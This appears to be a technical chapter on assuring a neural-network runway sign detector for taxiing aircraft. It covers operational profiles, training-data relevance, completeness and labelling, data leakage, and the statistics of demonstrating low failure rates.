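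The longer table is better, but by less than its length suggests. Several of the extra rows hold a single fixed value, including a pilot reaction time of zero seconds and a GPS error of zero. No real flight meets these assumptions exactly, though the zero reaction time follows earlier research. More seriously, the distribution column is empty except for the constants. Werner and colleagues explain that the distributions depend on the collected data, so a developer can fill in the column only after collecting the data. A safety case needs the opposite order, because a profile derived from the data set will always match it, and comparing the two then provides no evidence. The first version of the column has to come from the intended use, even if it contains only rough estimates.

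Choosing the range of each parameter takes as much care as choosing the parameters. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off component with an upper speed limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. Either the component is not meant for cargo aircraft, or the requirement is wrong and operators will discover the error. The component's domain in this example starts at −1,300 ft, but there is too little data from below sea level, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes from sea level upwards. Something other than the model must then handle airports below sea level.

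A developer can also narrow the domain because the network performs badly in part of it. EASA allows this, and suggests that work on the domain could stop once the component meets some of its performance requirements. Excluding rain lowers the sign detector's average miss rate in service to 4.25%. But the aircraft still taxis in the rain, so the crew would get no alert on one approach in five and would need to be told this. An exclusion is therefore acceptable only if the crew or the system can recognise the excluded condition, and if the safety assessment includes the time when the function is unavailable.

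### Combinations of conditions

In Werner and colleagues' format, including a value also includes every combination of it with the other included values. The format cannot express "rain, but only below 15 knots" or "not within ten minutes of de-icing", and the paper lists conditional and temporal limits as future work. In its guidance, EASA recognises that the range of one parameter may depend on another, and expects experts to review these dependencies. Until the format's tables can hold such limits, the engineer has to write them as separate rules.

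Kaakai and colleagues distinguish an edge case, where exactly one parameter is at its limit, from a corner case, at a vertex of the domain, where several are. Some corner cases fall outside the intended use. For example, an aircraft may reach a certain speed and a certain altitude, but not both at once. Eight parameters with four levels each give 65,536 combinations, which is too many to test, so the engineer has to pick out those in which one condition makes another worse. Rain at night is an obvious candidate, since wet tarmac reflects the floodlights.

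Grouping can hide such a combination. Suppose the 40% miss rate in rain averages 30% by day and 60% by night, with two thirds of the rainy test images taken by day. If two thirds of the rainy images in service are taken at night, the miss rate in rain becomes 50% and the overall rate rises from 11.4% to 13.4%, although the share of rainy images has not changed. Each group must be narrow enough for its miss rate to be roughly constant, or the test images within it must also follow the profile.

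Some combinations of conditions need their own limit, however rare they are. Heavy rain at night hides the sign from both the camera and the pilots, who are the main safeguard, so a missed detection is much more likely to end in an accident then than at noon. An average weighted only by frequency counts both misses equally.

### Estimating the profile

Logs are the best starting point. Flight recorders give taxiing speeds, schedules give the airports and times, and weather archives go back for years. These records have to be combined because the profile needs the weather at the moments when aircraft were taxiing. For example, an airport that closes at night has no night approaches, even if its winter nights are long. Logs from a trial are more suspect because the crew may have stayed on the ground in bad weather.

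Surveys provide information that logs lack, such as which routes the operator plans to open and how often ground crews clean the lens. People are poor at judging how often rare events happen, so surveys are better for identifying conditions than for estimating their frequency.

For measured quantities such as brightness and speed, the engineer can estimate a continuous distribution. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every logged value $z_i$ and averages them:

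$$\hat{q}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(z - z_i)$$

The function $K_h$ is a bump of width $h$ with a total area of 1. If $h$ is too small, conditions between the logged values appear impossible, and if it is too large, the estimate gives weight to conditions that never occur. The result depends mainly on $h$ in regions where observations are sparse, and these are often the regions of most interest for safety. The method works for a handful of parameters but not for the six million numbers in an image. A developer can first use another network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, but must then also argue in the safety case that the compression keeps the information that matters.

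Whatever the method, the result is uncertain, so the safety case should give a range. If 80 of 400 logged approaches were in rain, the usual 95% interval for the share of rain is about 16% to 24%. With the night share fixed at 30%, the overall miss rate then lies between 9.9% and 12.9%. But this interval treats the approaches as independent, and approaches on the same day share the weather. If the 400 approaches took place on 20 days, and it rained throughout four of them and not at all on the others, the log contains only 20 independent observations of the weather. The interval for the share of rain widens to between 6% and 44%, and the range for the miss rate to between about 6% and 20%. Twenty years of weather reports from the same airport would narrow these ranges far more than another week of trials.

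### Trying other profiles

Reliability engineers have long studied the effect of a wrong profile, and *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors* (Musa, 1994) is devoted to it. The effect is easy to calculate for the weighted sum. If the true share of group $j$ is $w_j + \delta_j$, the miss rate changes by $\sum_j \delta_j p_j$. Moving one percentage point of operation from clear daylight to rain adds 0.38 points to the miss rate, while moving it to night adds only 0.06. Effort spent on estimating the share of rain is therefore worth about six times as much as effort spent on the share of night.

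Because the overall miss rate is linear in the shares, its highest and lowest values lie at the ends of the plausible ranges. If rain could make up 10–25% of operation and clear nights 25–40%, the miss rate runs from 7.3% to 13.9%. Working backwards from the 10% limit is also useful. If clear nights make up 30% of operation, rain can make up at most 16.3%. A reviewer who knows the airports can judge that figure more easily than a complete distribution.

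The safety case should claim that the function meets its limit only if it does so under every plausible profile. These profiles must be written down before the test results arrive, because afterwards it is too easy to justify treating a dry year as typical. If the manufacturer sells the detector to several airlines, an airline that mostly flies freight at night in a wet climate may need its own safety case.

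Requiring the miss rate to be below the limit in every group largely removes the problem, because the weighted average is then below the limit whatever the shares. The developer no longer needs to know how often it rains, only that the rainy test images resemble real rain. This gives the strongest argument when the profile is uncertain, but it needs enough test data in every group, including rare ones.

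### Conditions nobody has listed

Werner and colleagues call a domain complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute for the system's intended use. They assume that any attribute missing from the table does not affect the system, and require someone to validate that assumption. But no test can validate it for an attribute that nobody has thought of. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for data that fall inside the domain according to the listed parameters but would fall outside it if one more parameter were listed. An airport that replaces its signs with LED panels might produce such data, because the panels flicker on camera even though the light, weather and speed are all within range.

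Test results can show that the description lacks a parameter. For example, the 8% miss rate at night might be the average of 3% at nine airports and 53% at a tenth, all with the same traffic. If none of the listed parameters explains the difference, one is missing, and a visit to the tenth airport will probably reveal it. Incident reports and other people's data sets can also expose missing parameters.

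An airport is a fairly controlled place, with regulated signs and few pedestrians. On a public road the list has no natural end. A safety case for such an environment can still make a claim about the conditions it lists, provided that it also limits the rest. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an approach involves an unlisted condition, and $P$ the failure probability in the listed ones. If the function fails every time in unlisted conditions, then

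$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon$$

If the sign detector met unlisted conditions on one approach in 5,000, failures on those approaches could use up its whole failure allowance, even if it worked perfectly on all the others.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If reviewers of 20,000 recorded approaches find six kinds of unusual condition that occurred once each, the estimate is 0.03%, which exceeds the allowance of 0.02%. The estimate assumes that future approaches will resemble past ones, and it counts only differences that the reviewers notice.

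When $\varepsilon$ is too large, the developer must either show that the function fails safely in at least some unlisted conditions or restrict it to settings where fewer things can happen. For example, a runtime monitor could detect unfamiliar images and withdraw the alert. A speed limit or a fixed list of airports narrows the claim but makes it easier to defend.

### Signs of a weak description

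Reviewers can often spot a poor description before they see any test results:

- The shares in the profile match the composition of the data set to the last percentage point. Someone has probably copied them from it.
- The table includes "light rain" but gives no rate of rainfall, so nobody can tell where the domain ends.
- Fog is outside the domain, but nothing on the aircraft measures visibility and the crew have no instruction to switch the function off.
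- Nobody can tell whether the percentages refer to images, approaches or hours. If aircraft taxi at half speed in rain, the camera takes twice as many images per approach, and rain on 20% of approaches becomes a third of all images.
- The profile has no date and no period of validity. Pai notes that the miss probability stays constant only as long as the distribution of inputs does.
- The people who will operate the aircraft have never seen the document. A dispatcher could have told the authors about the cargo flights in five minutes.
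- Testing turned up surprising failures, but the list of parameters is the same as it was at the start of the project.

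## Judging whether the training data stand for the intended function

Once the domain and the profile are written down, a reviewer can compare the training data with them. This comparison matters because the examples replace most of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, consider them a poor substitute. They also assessed the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars. Without a specification, only about half of these methods still apply, even if people can read the implementation. The safety case needs an argument about the data to make up for some of this loss.

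### What counts as approximating well enough

Ideally, the trained network $h$ would give the same output as the target function $f$ for every image. No finite set of examples can establish that, so learning theory settles for less. Pai refers to the standard notion of a "probably approximately correct" model, which means roughly

$$\Pr\nolimits_T\big(R(h) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $R(h)$ is the generalisation error, $\varepsilon$ is the error the developer can tolerate (0.124 for the sign detector), and $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a misleading training set $T$. The statement assumes that the training images come from the same distribution as the images in operation, and it covers only the average error. A safety case also needs a limit on the miss rate $p_j$ in every group of conditions $j$ that matters for safety.

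Better data can remove only part of the error. To see which part, let $h_{\mathcal H}$ be the best network that the chosen design could represent, and $h_T$ the one that fits the training set best. Then

$$R(h) = \underbrace{R(h_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(h_T) - R(h_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(h) - R(h_T)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The approximation error would remain even with unlimited data. It includes missed signs that no network could find because a fuel truck hides them. The estimation error arises because the training set is too small or leaves something out. The optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops before it finds the best fit. This error can be negative, since stopping early sometimes helps.

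Nobody can measure the three parts directly, but comparing error rates gives a rough diagnosis. Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in its training images, 4% in new images from the same airports and 9% at airports that the training set lacks. The 1% suggests that the design and the algorithm are adequate, although a network that had memorised its training images would score just as well. More images from the same airports might reduce the 4%, but they would do little about the additional five percentage points at new airports. To reduce those, the developer needs images from more airports.

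### Networks that pass the test for the wrong reasons

A network can meet its average limit of 10% and still miss every sign on wet nights, if such nights are rare enough. Training does little to prevent this, because the loss is usually an average too. A slight improvement in clear daylight can reduce the loss as much as fixing the failures on wet nights. As Salay and Czarnecki point out, even a representative training set may contain too few of the dangerous cases, which are often rare.

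A network can also rely on the wrong feature, as the classifier that recognised bears by the snow behind them did. Researchers call this shortcut learning. If every "no entry" sign in the training images stands beside a blue taxiway light, the network may learn to detect the light instead of the sign. Test images from the same airports contain the same lights, so the test score will not reveal the shortcut. A developer can check for it by erasing the sign from some images and leaving the light; if the network still reports a sign, it is using the light.

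A related problem is underspecification, where many different networks fit the data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. The conditions for it arise in Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example. Training involves chance, so each run produces a different network, and several meet the requirements on the internal test data. They suggest choosing the network with the best trade-off between misses and false detections. This rule is sensible, but it compares the networks only on images like those on which they have already met the requirements.

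Suppose five sign detectors, which differ only in their random starting weights, all miss between 4.5% and 5% of signs in the test images, but their miss rates on wet nights range from 12% to 35%. The training data do not determine how to handle wet nights, so a developer who picks the detector with the best average leaves its wet-night performance to chance. Comparing the detectors on each group of images takes little effort once they are trained, and a wide spread shows where more data are needed. A narrow spread is less informative because all five may have learned the same shortcut. Since starting weights alone can change performance this much, a network retrained on identical data needs its own tests.

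### Relevance

From a survey of the literature, Paterson and colleagues identified four properties that data need for assurance: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For the sign detector, the requirements might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Property | Checkable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every real image comes from the aircraft's type of camera, at one of the twelve airports, and has gone through the same pre-processing as in flight | Records for each image; comparison of brightness, blur and sign size with recordings from service |
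| Completeness | Every pair of listed conditions that can occur in service appears in at least 50 approaches, from three or more airports | Count for each pair; reasons for every pair left out |
| Balance | Wet nights make up 8–10% of training images, and one image in ten shows an object that resembles a "no entry" sign | Composition of the set; misses and false alarms for each group |
| Accuracy | At most 0.5% of visible signs lack a label, and box edges are within one pixel for signs beyond 60 m | Second labelling of a random sample by people who have not seen the first labels |

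Relevance usually fails because someone reuses data made for another purpose. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) gives unusually concrete data requirements for an airport sign detector. It specifies three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges for the camera's height, sideways offset and distance, which runs from 10 to 16 m. Pai's detector has to find signs from 85 m, where a sign one metre wide takes up about 20 pixels. With the same camera, that sign would take up roughly 100 to 170 pixels at the distances in this data set. The set covers rain, snow and fog, but none of its signs appear as small in the image as those that must be detected for a timely stop.

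Paterson and colleagues require that images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera. Their evidence is that the images come from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether that is sufficient. The team also requires that every sign be one found on UK roads, so they remove the signs that do not apply from their German images. The remaining images still show German roads, with most signs on the right instead of the left. A few hundred images taken on UK roads with the vehicle's actual camera would be a useful check on both points.

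Public benchmarks have the same limitation. Bloomfield and colleagues accept results on a generic image collection as evidence of how fast a network runs, but think they are unlikely to support a claim about its accuracy in a particular application.

### Completeness and combinations of conditions

The data requirements in *Runway Sign Classifier* allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations of airport, weather, time of day, distance, height and offset. The published table lists 552 images, so more than half of the combinations cannot appear. The table counts images for each condition separately. Each condition looks reasonably well covered, with 108 images in rain and 144 at dusk, but the table does not show whether any image has rain at dusk.

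Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, so engineers often count combinations of $k$ conditions at a time:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{combinations of } k \text{ conditions present in the data}}{\text{possible combinations of } k \text{ conditions}}$$

This measure is called k-projection coverage. For $k = 2$, the requirements for airport signs contain only 166 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images would cover every pair. Full pair coverage is therefore a realistic but weak target.

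In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tried coverage and other data-quality measures on two vision functions. One was a network that labels each pixel in the view from a train, for example as track, vegetation or sky. They trained it on 4,200 images from RailSem19, a public collection, and tested it on 1,000. It achieved a mean intersection over union of 57.68%. This measure is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

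The data covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels. Sahu and Carlan then noticed that the weather labels included sun, rain and cloud, but not fog. They added artificial fog to every test image, and the score fell to 43.87%. With random noise to simulate a noisy sensor, it fell to about 5%.

The other function recognised stop signs in a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign. It missed 3.33% of the stop signs. The data included no snow, and when Sahu and Carlan added it artificially, the miss rate rose to 32.6%.

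Coverage was nearly perfect despite the gap for fog, because the measure counts only combinations of labels already on the list. Someone found the gap by comparing the list with the weather that trains meet. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough to count a combination as covered. A requirement should therefore set a minimum number of examples for each combination, and for the sign detector it should count approaches rather than images.

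Their method treats a fall in performance as a sign that the new test data are good. By this rule alone, data that no camera could produce would count as good, so they add that someone must check whether each condition can occur in service. For example, they generated images to trigger combinations of neuron activity that the test set lacked, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them. The significance of this figure for safety is unclear without knowing whether a camera could ever record such images.

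### Synthetic data and their resemblance to reality

The snow and fog in these experiments were artificial because Sahu and Carlan lacked the resources to collect real images, and they leave open whether artificial test data are an acceptable replacement. The answer depends on the claim the data are meant to support. A network's failure in artificial snow gives the developer a good reason to record real snow, but a network may succeed because the artificial snow was too easy.

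Dmitriev and colleagues trained two different networks, each on images from a different flight simulator, so that a monitor could compare their outputs. One network reached an average precision of 100% on its test set. They report no test on real images, so the result supports a claim only about simulated airports. Collecting real footage is expensive but possible. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports that Airbus fitted out 400 flights over two years to collect video. One network correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) of objects from the taxiing footage. The tasks and networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a reviewer who sees a perfect score on simulated images should ask how hard the test was.

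To justify using synthetic rain, the developer can add it to dry images of certain signs and compare the results with real rainy images of the same signs at similar distances. If the detector misses 40% of signs in real rain and 15% in synthetic rain, the simulation leaves out something that affects detection. Similar averages are encouraging, but the detector should also miss the same signs in both. A developer can also train a second network to tell real images from synthetic ones. Neither outcome is conclusive, because that network may pick up a harmless difference, such as file compression, or miss one that affects the detector.

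These comparisons need some real images of the condition, but developers usually turn to simulation because they have few. A practical compromise is to use synthetic images freely in training and keep the real ones for testing. The final result then does not depend on the quality of the simulation, although a small real sample supports only a modest claim.

### Balance and deliberate oversampling

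Paterson and colleagues require an equal number of samples for each road sign in the UK's Highway Code. They merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. Equal class sizes are easy to check but have no particular connection with safety. For the sign detector, balance mainly concerns how much of the data shows difficult conditions and how much shows objects that resemble a sign. Pai's derivation assumes that no such objects are present, and a developer who wants to drop this assumption needs many images of them.

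If group $j$ makes up a share $t_j$ of the training images, training tries to minimise something close to $\sum_j t_j\,p_j$. In operation, the average miss rate is $\sum_j w_j\,p_j$, with shares $w_j$ from the operational profile. Setting $t_j = w_j$ aims for the best average in service. A safety team may prefer

$$t_j = \frac{w_j\,c_j}{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}$$

where $c_j$ is the relative harm of a miss in group $j$. If wet nights make up 2% of operation and a miss then is five times as harmful, their share of the training data should be 10/108, or about 9%. This gives reviewers a justification they can examine, since they can dispute the factor of five. The developer must also show that performance in ordinary conditions has not fallen below its own limit.

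Oversampling changes how the network's confidence values should be read. Suppose half of the training images contain a sign, but only one in 200 does in operation. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 among the training images. In operation the odds fall to 9 × 0.005/0.995, or about 0.045, so only about 4% of such detections would be correct. The calculation assumes the confidence values were accurate for the training mix and only the proportions have changed. A developer has to recalibrate the values on data with realistic proportions before any other part of the system uses them.

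Copying images does not add information either. A team that repeats 50 wet-night images twenty times still has only 50 distinct images, and the network may memorise them. Rebalancing can also fail to help. In a two-year project for EASA that ended in 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in a collision-avoidance network for drones, and neither clearly improved generalisation (*MLEAP Final Report*). The safety case should therefore rest on the results for each group and use the composition of the data only to explain them.

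### How wrong labels limit a claim

Labels must be accurate in both content and position. If a labeller draws a box two pixels too far to the right and two pixels too low, its intersection over union with the true box is 95% for a square sign 160 pixels wide, but only 68% for one 20 pixels wide. Distant signs appear smaller, so they need the most careful labelling, but they are also the hardest for people to see.

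Evidence about labels has to match the requirement. Paterson and colleagues require each box to contain the whole stop sign, including any hidden part. They offer staff training and random checks as evidence, but the training they describe covers partly hidden vehicles rather than stop signs. Well-documented data can also have gaps. The table from Dmitriev and colleagues lists only 480 weather labels for 552 images, so at least 72 images (13%) have no weather label.

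Wrong labels in the test data limit how accurately a test can measure a network's error rate. If 1% of 100,000 images labelled "sign" or "no sign" have the wrong label, a perfect network would disagree with all 1,000 wrong labels and appear to have an error rate of 1%. A network with a measured error rate of 0.1% disagrees with only 100 labels, so it must agree with at least 900 of the wrong ones, and its true error rate is at least 0.9%.

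In general, let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, $m$ the measured error rate and $r$ the true error rate on these images. With only two possible answers, the network and the label disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

$$|m - e| \le r \le m + e$$

Supporting a claim that $r$ is at most 0.1% requires $m + e$ to be at most 0.1%. A set with 1% wrong labels cannot meet this requirement, however large it is. It can still support the detector's per-image limit of 10% if the measured rate is 9% or lower, but it is far too inaccurate for the limit of one missed sign in 5,000 approaches.

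Checking every disagreement between the network and the labels corrects some errors but leaves those where both are wrong, which make the network look more accurate than it is. The team therefore also has to check a random sample of the agreements. A second labeller is of limited help, because people tend to make mistakes on the same half-hidden or distant signs. If two people each mislabelled 1% of images independently, they would both get the same image wrong only once in 10,000. If the second person instead repeats a fifth of the first person's errors, 0.2% of labels remain wrong without any disagreement to reveal them. The surveyed airport map is a better check, because its errors don't depend on how visible a sign is. Combined with the aircraft's position, it also shows where a labeller overlooked a sign. Without the map, a sign that nobody labelled never counts as a miss, and if the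 network detects it, the detection counts as a false alarm.

### Leakage and provenance

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process and makes the test result too good. This happens easily with video. Suppose each approach yields 12 images, and a developer randomly puts 80% of all images into the training set and the rest into the test set. For any test image, the chance that none of the other 11 images from the same approach went into training is 0.2¹¹, or about two in a hundred million. Almost every test image then has a near-duplicate in the training set, so a network that memorises images would do very well on the test.

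The developer should therefore assign whole approaches, and often whole days or airports, to either the training set or the test set, depending on the claim. If the aircraft will use only the same twelve airports, the network will be used on the same physical signs in service, so those signs may appear in both sets as long as the days differ. If the manufacturer claims that the detector works at new airports, the test set must contain only airports that are not in the training set.

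Paterson and colleagues separate the development data, the internal test data for comparing candidate networks, and the verification data, which the developers never handle. Information can still leak through repeated use of the verification data. If the developers learn which verification images a network missed and adjust the next version accordingly, those images have become development data. Information also leaks when a developer adds artificial rain to a test image and puts the copy into the training set.

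Dmitriev and colleagues keep the data for their two networks in separate repositories. This prevents files from crossing over by accident, but the two datasets can still be similar because they follow the same data requirements, including the same three airports. A condition missing from the requirements may therefore be missing from both datasets.

To investigate a leak, the team needs to know where each image came from. A useful record gives the aircraft, camera, date and airport, the versions of the pre-processing and labelling software, the labeller, and every later change. If someone discovers that a camera was out of focus throughout March, the team can find all the affected images. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which concerns a network that detects runways, proposes version control and a hash, a short code computed from the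 data that changes if anyone edits the data or a file becomes corrupted. The paper also proposes that an internal certification team approve each data collection campaign.

A hash proves that the data have not changed since someone computed it, but not that the labels are correct. The controls also do not cover images that other people collected. The runway network started from weights trained on large public image collections, and its developers did not control how those images were gathered or labelled.

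### What a data argument cannot show

Even a data set that meets all of these requirements doesn't guarantee a good network. The five detectors in the earlier example were trained on the same data but behaved differently on wet nights.

Software also cannot judge the data without expert help. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and tested methods from research and industry on tabular, image and speech data. Many methods gave useful information, but none could isolate even some of these factors, and experts had to interpret all the results carefully. The project recommends using the operational design domain to decide what to collect at the start, then using the trained network's errors to find what is still missing.

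Generalisation bounds are formulas that limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. In the project's tests on aviation tasks, they gave precise values for networks of moderate size but inconclusive results for deep networks. They also rest on assumptions about the quality of the data, which the developer would have to justify separately. For a deep network such as the sign detector, the data argument can therefore explain why a low miss rate is plausible, but the developer still has to measure that rate on images the network has never been given.

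## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

In testing, the sign detector's network may miss the sign in at most 10% of images, and the complete function may fail to confirm at most one sign in 5,000. A test only counts misses in a sample, so the sample must be large enough that a detector that exceeds either limit would be unlikely to pass by luck.

### The per-image limit

For the first limit, Pai takes the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about how far an average can stray from its expected value:

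$$\Pr\big(|R(h) - \hat{R}(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le \delta = 2e^{-2\eta\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $R(h)$ is the generalisation error, and $\hat{R}(h)$ is the miss rate measured on $\eta$ independent images. The developer will tolerate a difference of at most $\varepsilon$ between them, and $\delta$ is the upper limit on the probability of a larger difference. Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the gap between the 0.1 requirement and the 0.124 ceiling, and $\delta$ to 0.001. The formula then gives a sample size of 26,393 images. If a network misses 10% of them, its true miss probability is at most 0.112, unless the difference exceeds $\varepsilon$, which has a probability of at most 0.001.

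Pai describes this number as a pessimistic worst case, because the inequality holds whatever the distribution of the data. It therefore covers a network that is wrong half the time, when test results vary most. For a miss probability near 0.1, the normal approximation to the binomial gives about 6,800 images with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The inequality also covers errors in both directions, although only underestimating the miss probability is dangerous. If the developer only needs a network at the 0.124 ceiling to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a measured miss rate of 0.1 or lower, about 1,800 independent images are enough.

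Independence is the expensive part. If misses on any two images of the same sign have a correlation $\rho$, then $m$ images of that sign carry roughly as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 12 images of one approach count as about six. Five thousand images of one sign count as ten, and filming it for another week would not raise the total, because $m_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$.

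The formula also assumes that the network was finished before anyone sampled the images. Pai suggests using the same procedure to size the training set, but training fits the network to those images. A valid bound would have to cover every network that training could have produced, which would require far more images.

### Testing whole approaches

Because misses cluster, a network can meet the per-image limit while the function fails too often. The developer therefore has to test the limit of one in 5,000 directly, and the unit of that test is one approach to one sign. If the function fails on a fraction $p$ of approaches, the chance of $n$ independent approaches without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 2\times10^{-4}$ this chance falls to 5% when

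$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0002)} \approx 14{,}978$$

About 15,000 approaches without a miss therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. A function exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of such a result, and a worse function would have a smaller chance. As a rule of thumb, supporting a claimed failure rate of $p$ at this confidence level takes about $3/p$ trials without a failure.

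Counting images instead can be misleading, as pedestrian tracking shows. Bloomfield and colleagues compare four trackers on a public benchmark with 759 tracked objects in 5,919 frames. The strongest tracker missed 24% of individual appearances. If those misses had been independent, it would have followed nearly every object most of the time, but it lost 21.9% of them for most of their appearances. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt claims that detecting an object over several images improves performance.

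Approaches can also depend on each other. Suppose the function works perfectly except on one day in 500, when fresh snow sticks to the signs and it misses a tenth of them. Its average failure rate is 2×10⁻⁴. If the team records 100 approaches a day for 150 days, there is a 74% chance that none of those days has such snow and the test records no failures. If the approaches were independent, the chance of recording no failures would be 5%. Spreading the same number of approaches over several winters takes longer but makes the test much stronger.

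If an aircraft approaches two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches require 7,500 flights. Airbus collected video on a few hundred flights over two years, which would provide fewer than 1,000 approaches.

### When the test turns up a miss

A single miss does not prove that the function breaks its limit, but it does raise the number of approaches the claim needs. The exact binomial method, also known as the Clopper–Pearson method, gives the upper confidence limit $p_U$ for $k$ misses in $n$ approaches by solving

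$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One miss in 15,000 approaches gives an upper limit of 3.2×10⁻⁴, which exceeds the permitted rate even though the observed rate is only a third of it. The textbook formula that adds and subtracts about two standard errors is no use here because, with no misses, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that misses never happen.

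| Misses allowed | Approaches required | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 46% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% |

The last column is a reason not to plan the smallest possible test. A function with half the allowed failure rate would still fail the 15,000-approach test nearly four times out of five. To have a 74% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be a tenth of the allowed rate.

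The team must choose its row before testing starts. Suppose it plans for no misses but, after seeing one, extends the test to 23,700 approaches and accepts the function if there are no more. A function exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team retrains the network to fix the miss, the approaches already completed tested a different network. Bloomfield and colleagues insist that evidence for a reliability claim come from the same version of the software, and they think data from earlier versions of a learned component are unlikely to be usable.

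Recorded images make this easier for the sign detector. The detector does not steer the aircraft, so a team can replay old approaches through the new network without flying them again. The replay is an independent test only if the developers have not learned from those recordings.

### Using evidence from before the test

The 95% in these calculations is not the probability that the function meets its limit. It describes how reliably the test rejects a function that doesn't. A probability for the function itself requires a prior distribution $F(x)$, which expresses how plausible each failure rate $x$ was before the test. After $k$ failures in $n$ approaches, each rate receives a weight $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$, which is proportional to the chance of that result if $x$ is the true rate. For the unknown rate $X$, Bayes' rule then gives

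$$\Pr(X \le p \mid k, n) = \frac{\int_0^p L(x)\,dF(x)}{\int_0^1 L(x)\,dF(x)}$$

With a uniform prior, the detector must complete 14,977 approaches without a failure, one fewer than before. But a uniform prior treats a failure rate above 50% as being as likely as one below it, which nobody who had seen the detector work would believe. More realistic priors usually reduce the testing required, and whoever wants the detector approved has an incentive to choose a favorable one.

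Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe for self-driving cars, limits this freedom. An expert states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some value $g$. The calculation then uses whichever prior is least favourable to the claim among all those that fit the statement. For a clean test and a limit $p$ above $g$, that prior places the probability $\theta$ exactly at $g$ and the rest just above $p$, where a bad function is hardest to expose. This gives

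$$\Pr(X \le p \mid 0, n) \ge \frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With $g = 10^{-4}$, half the sign detector's limit, an expert who starts 90% confident needs about 7,500 clean approaches to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs about 29,400, and one who starts at 10% needs about 51,400. When prior evidence is weak, this cautious method requires more approaches than the ordinary test, which ignores the prior. The saving at 90% is less impressive than it looks, since the expert only had to move from 90% to 95%.

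The prior confidence needs a source, such as the argument about the training data or experience with similar detectors. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge. A reviewer can ask the expert to write down the figure and the reasons for it before the test. If the reasons include results on the same approaches as the test, the calculation counts those results twice.

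### Failure rates too low to test

The sign detector's failure-rate limit is lenient because the pilots also look for signs. If the detector were the only safeguard and its limit were 10⁻⁷ per approach, testing would take 30 million approaches without a failure. Testing to aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

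Littlewood and Strigini (1993) raised this problem for ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warning that the requirements for the most critical systems often lie at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Even after 15,000 approaches without a failure, a function has only about an even chance of completing the next 15,000 without one, starting from a uniform prior. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

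Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and concluded that a developer would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Distances like these would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries.

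In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND paper *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are more common because seat belts and airbags will continue to prevent most of them from killing anyone. By Bishop's reading of the paper's graph, a million miles would then be enough for 95% confidence that the cars crash no more often than human drivers, and 100 cars could together drive that distance in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

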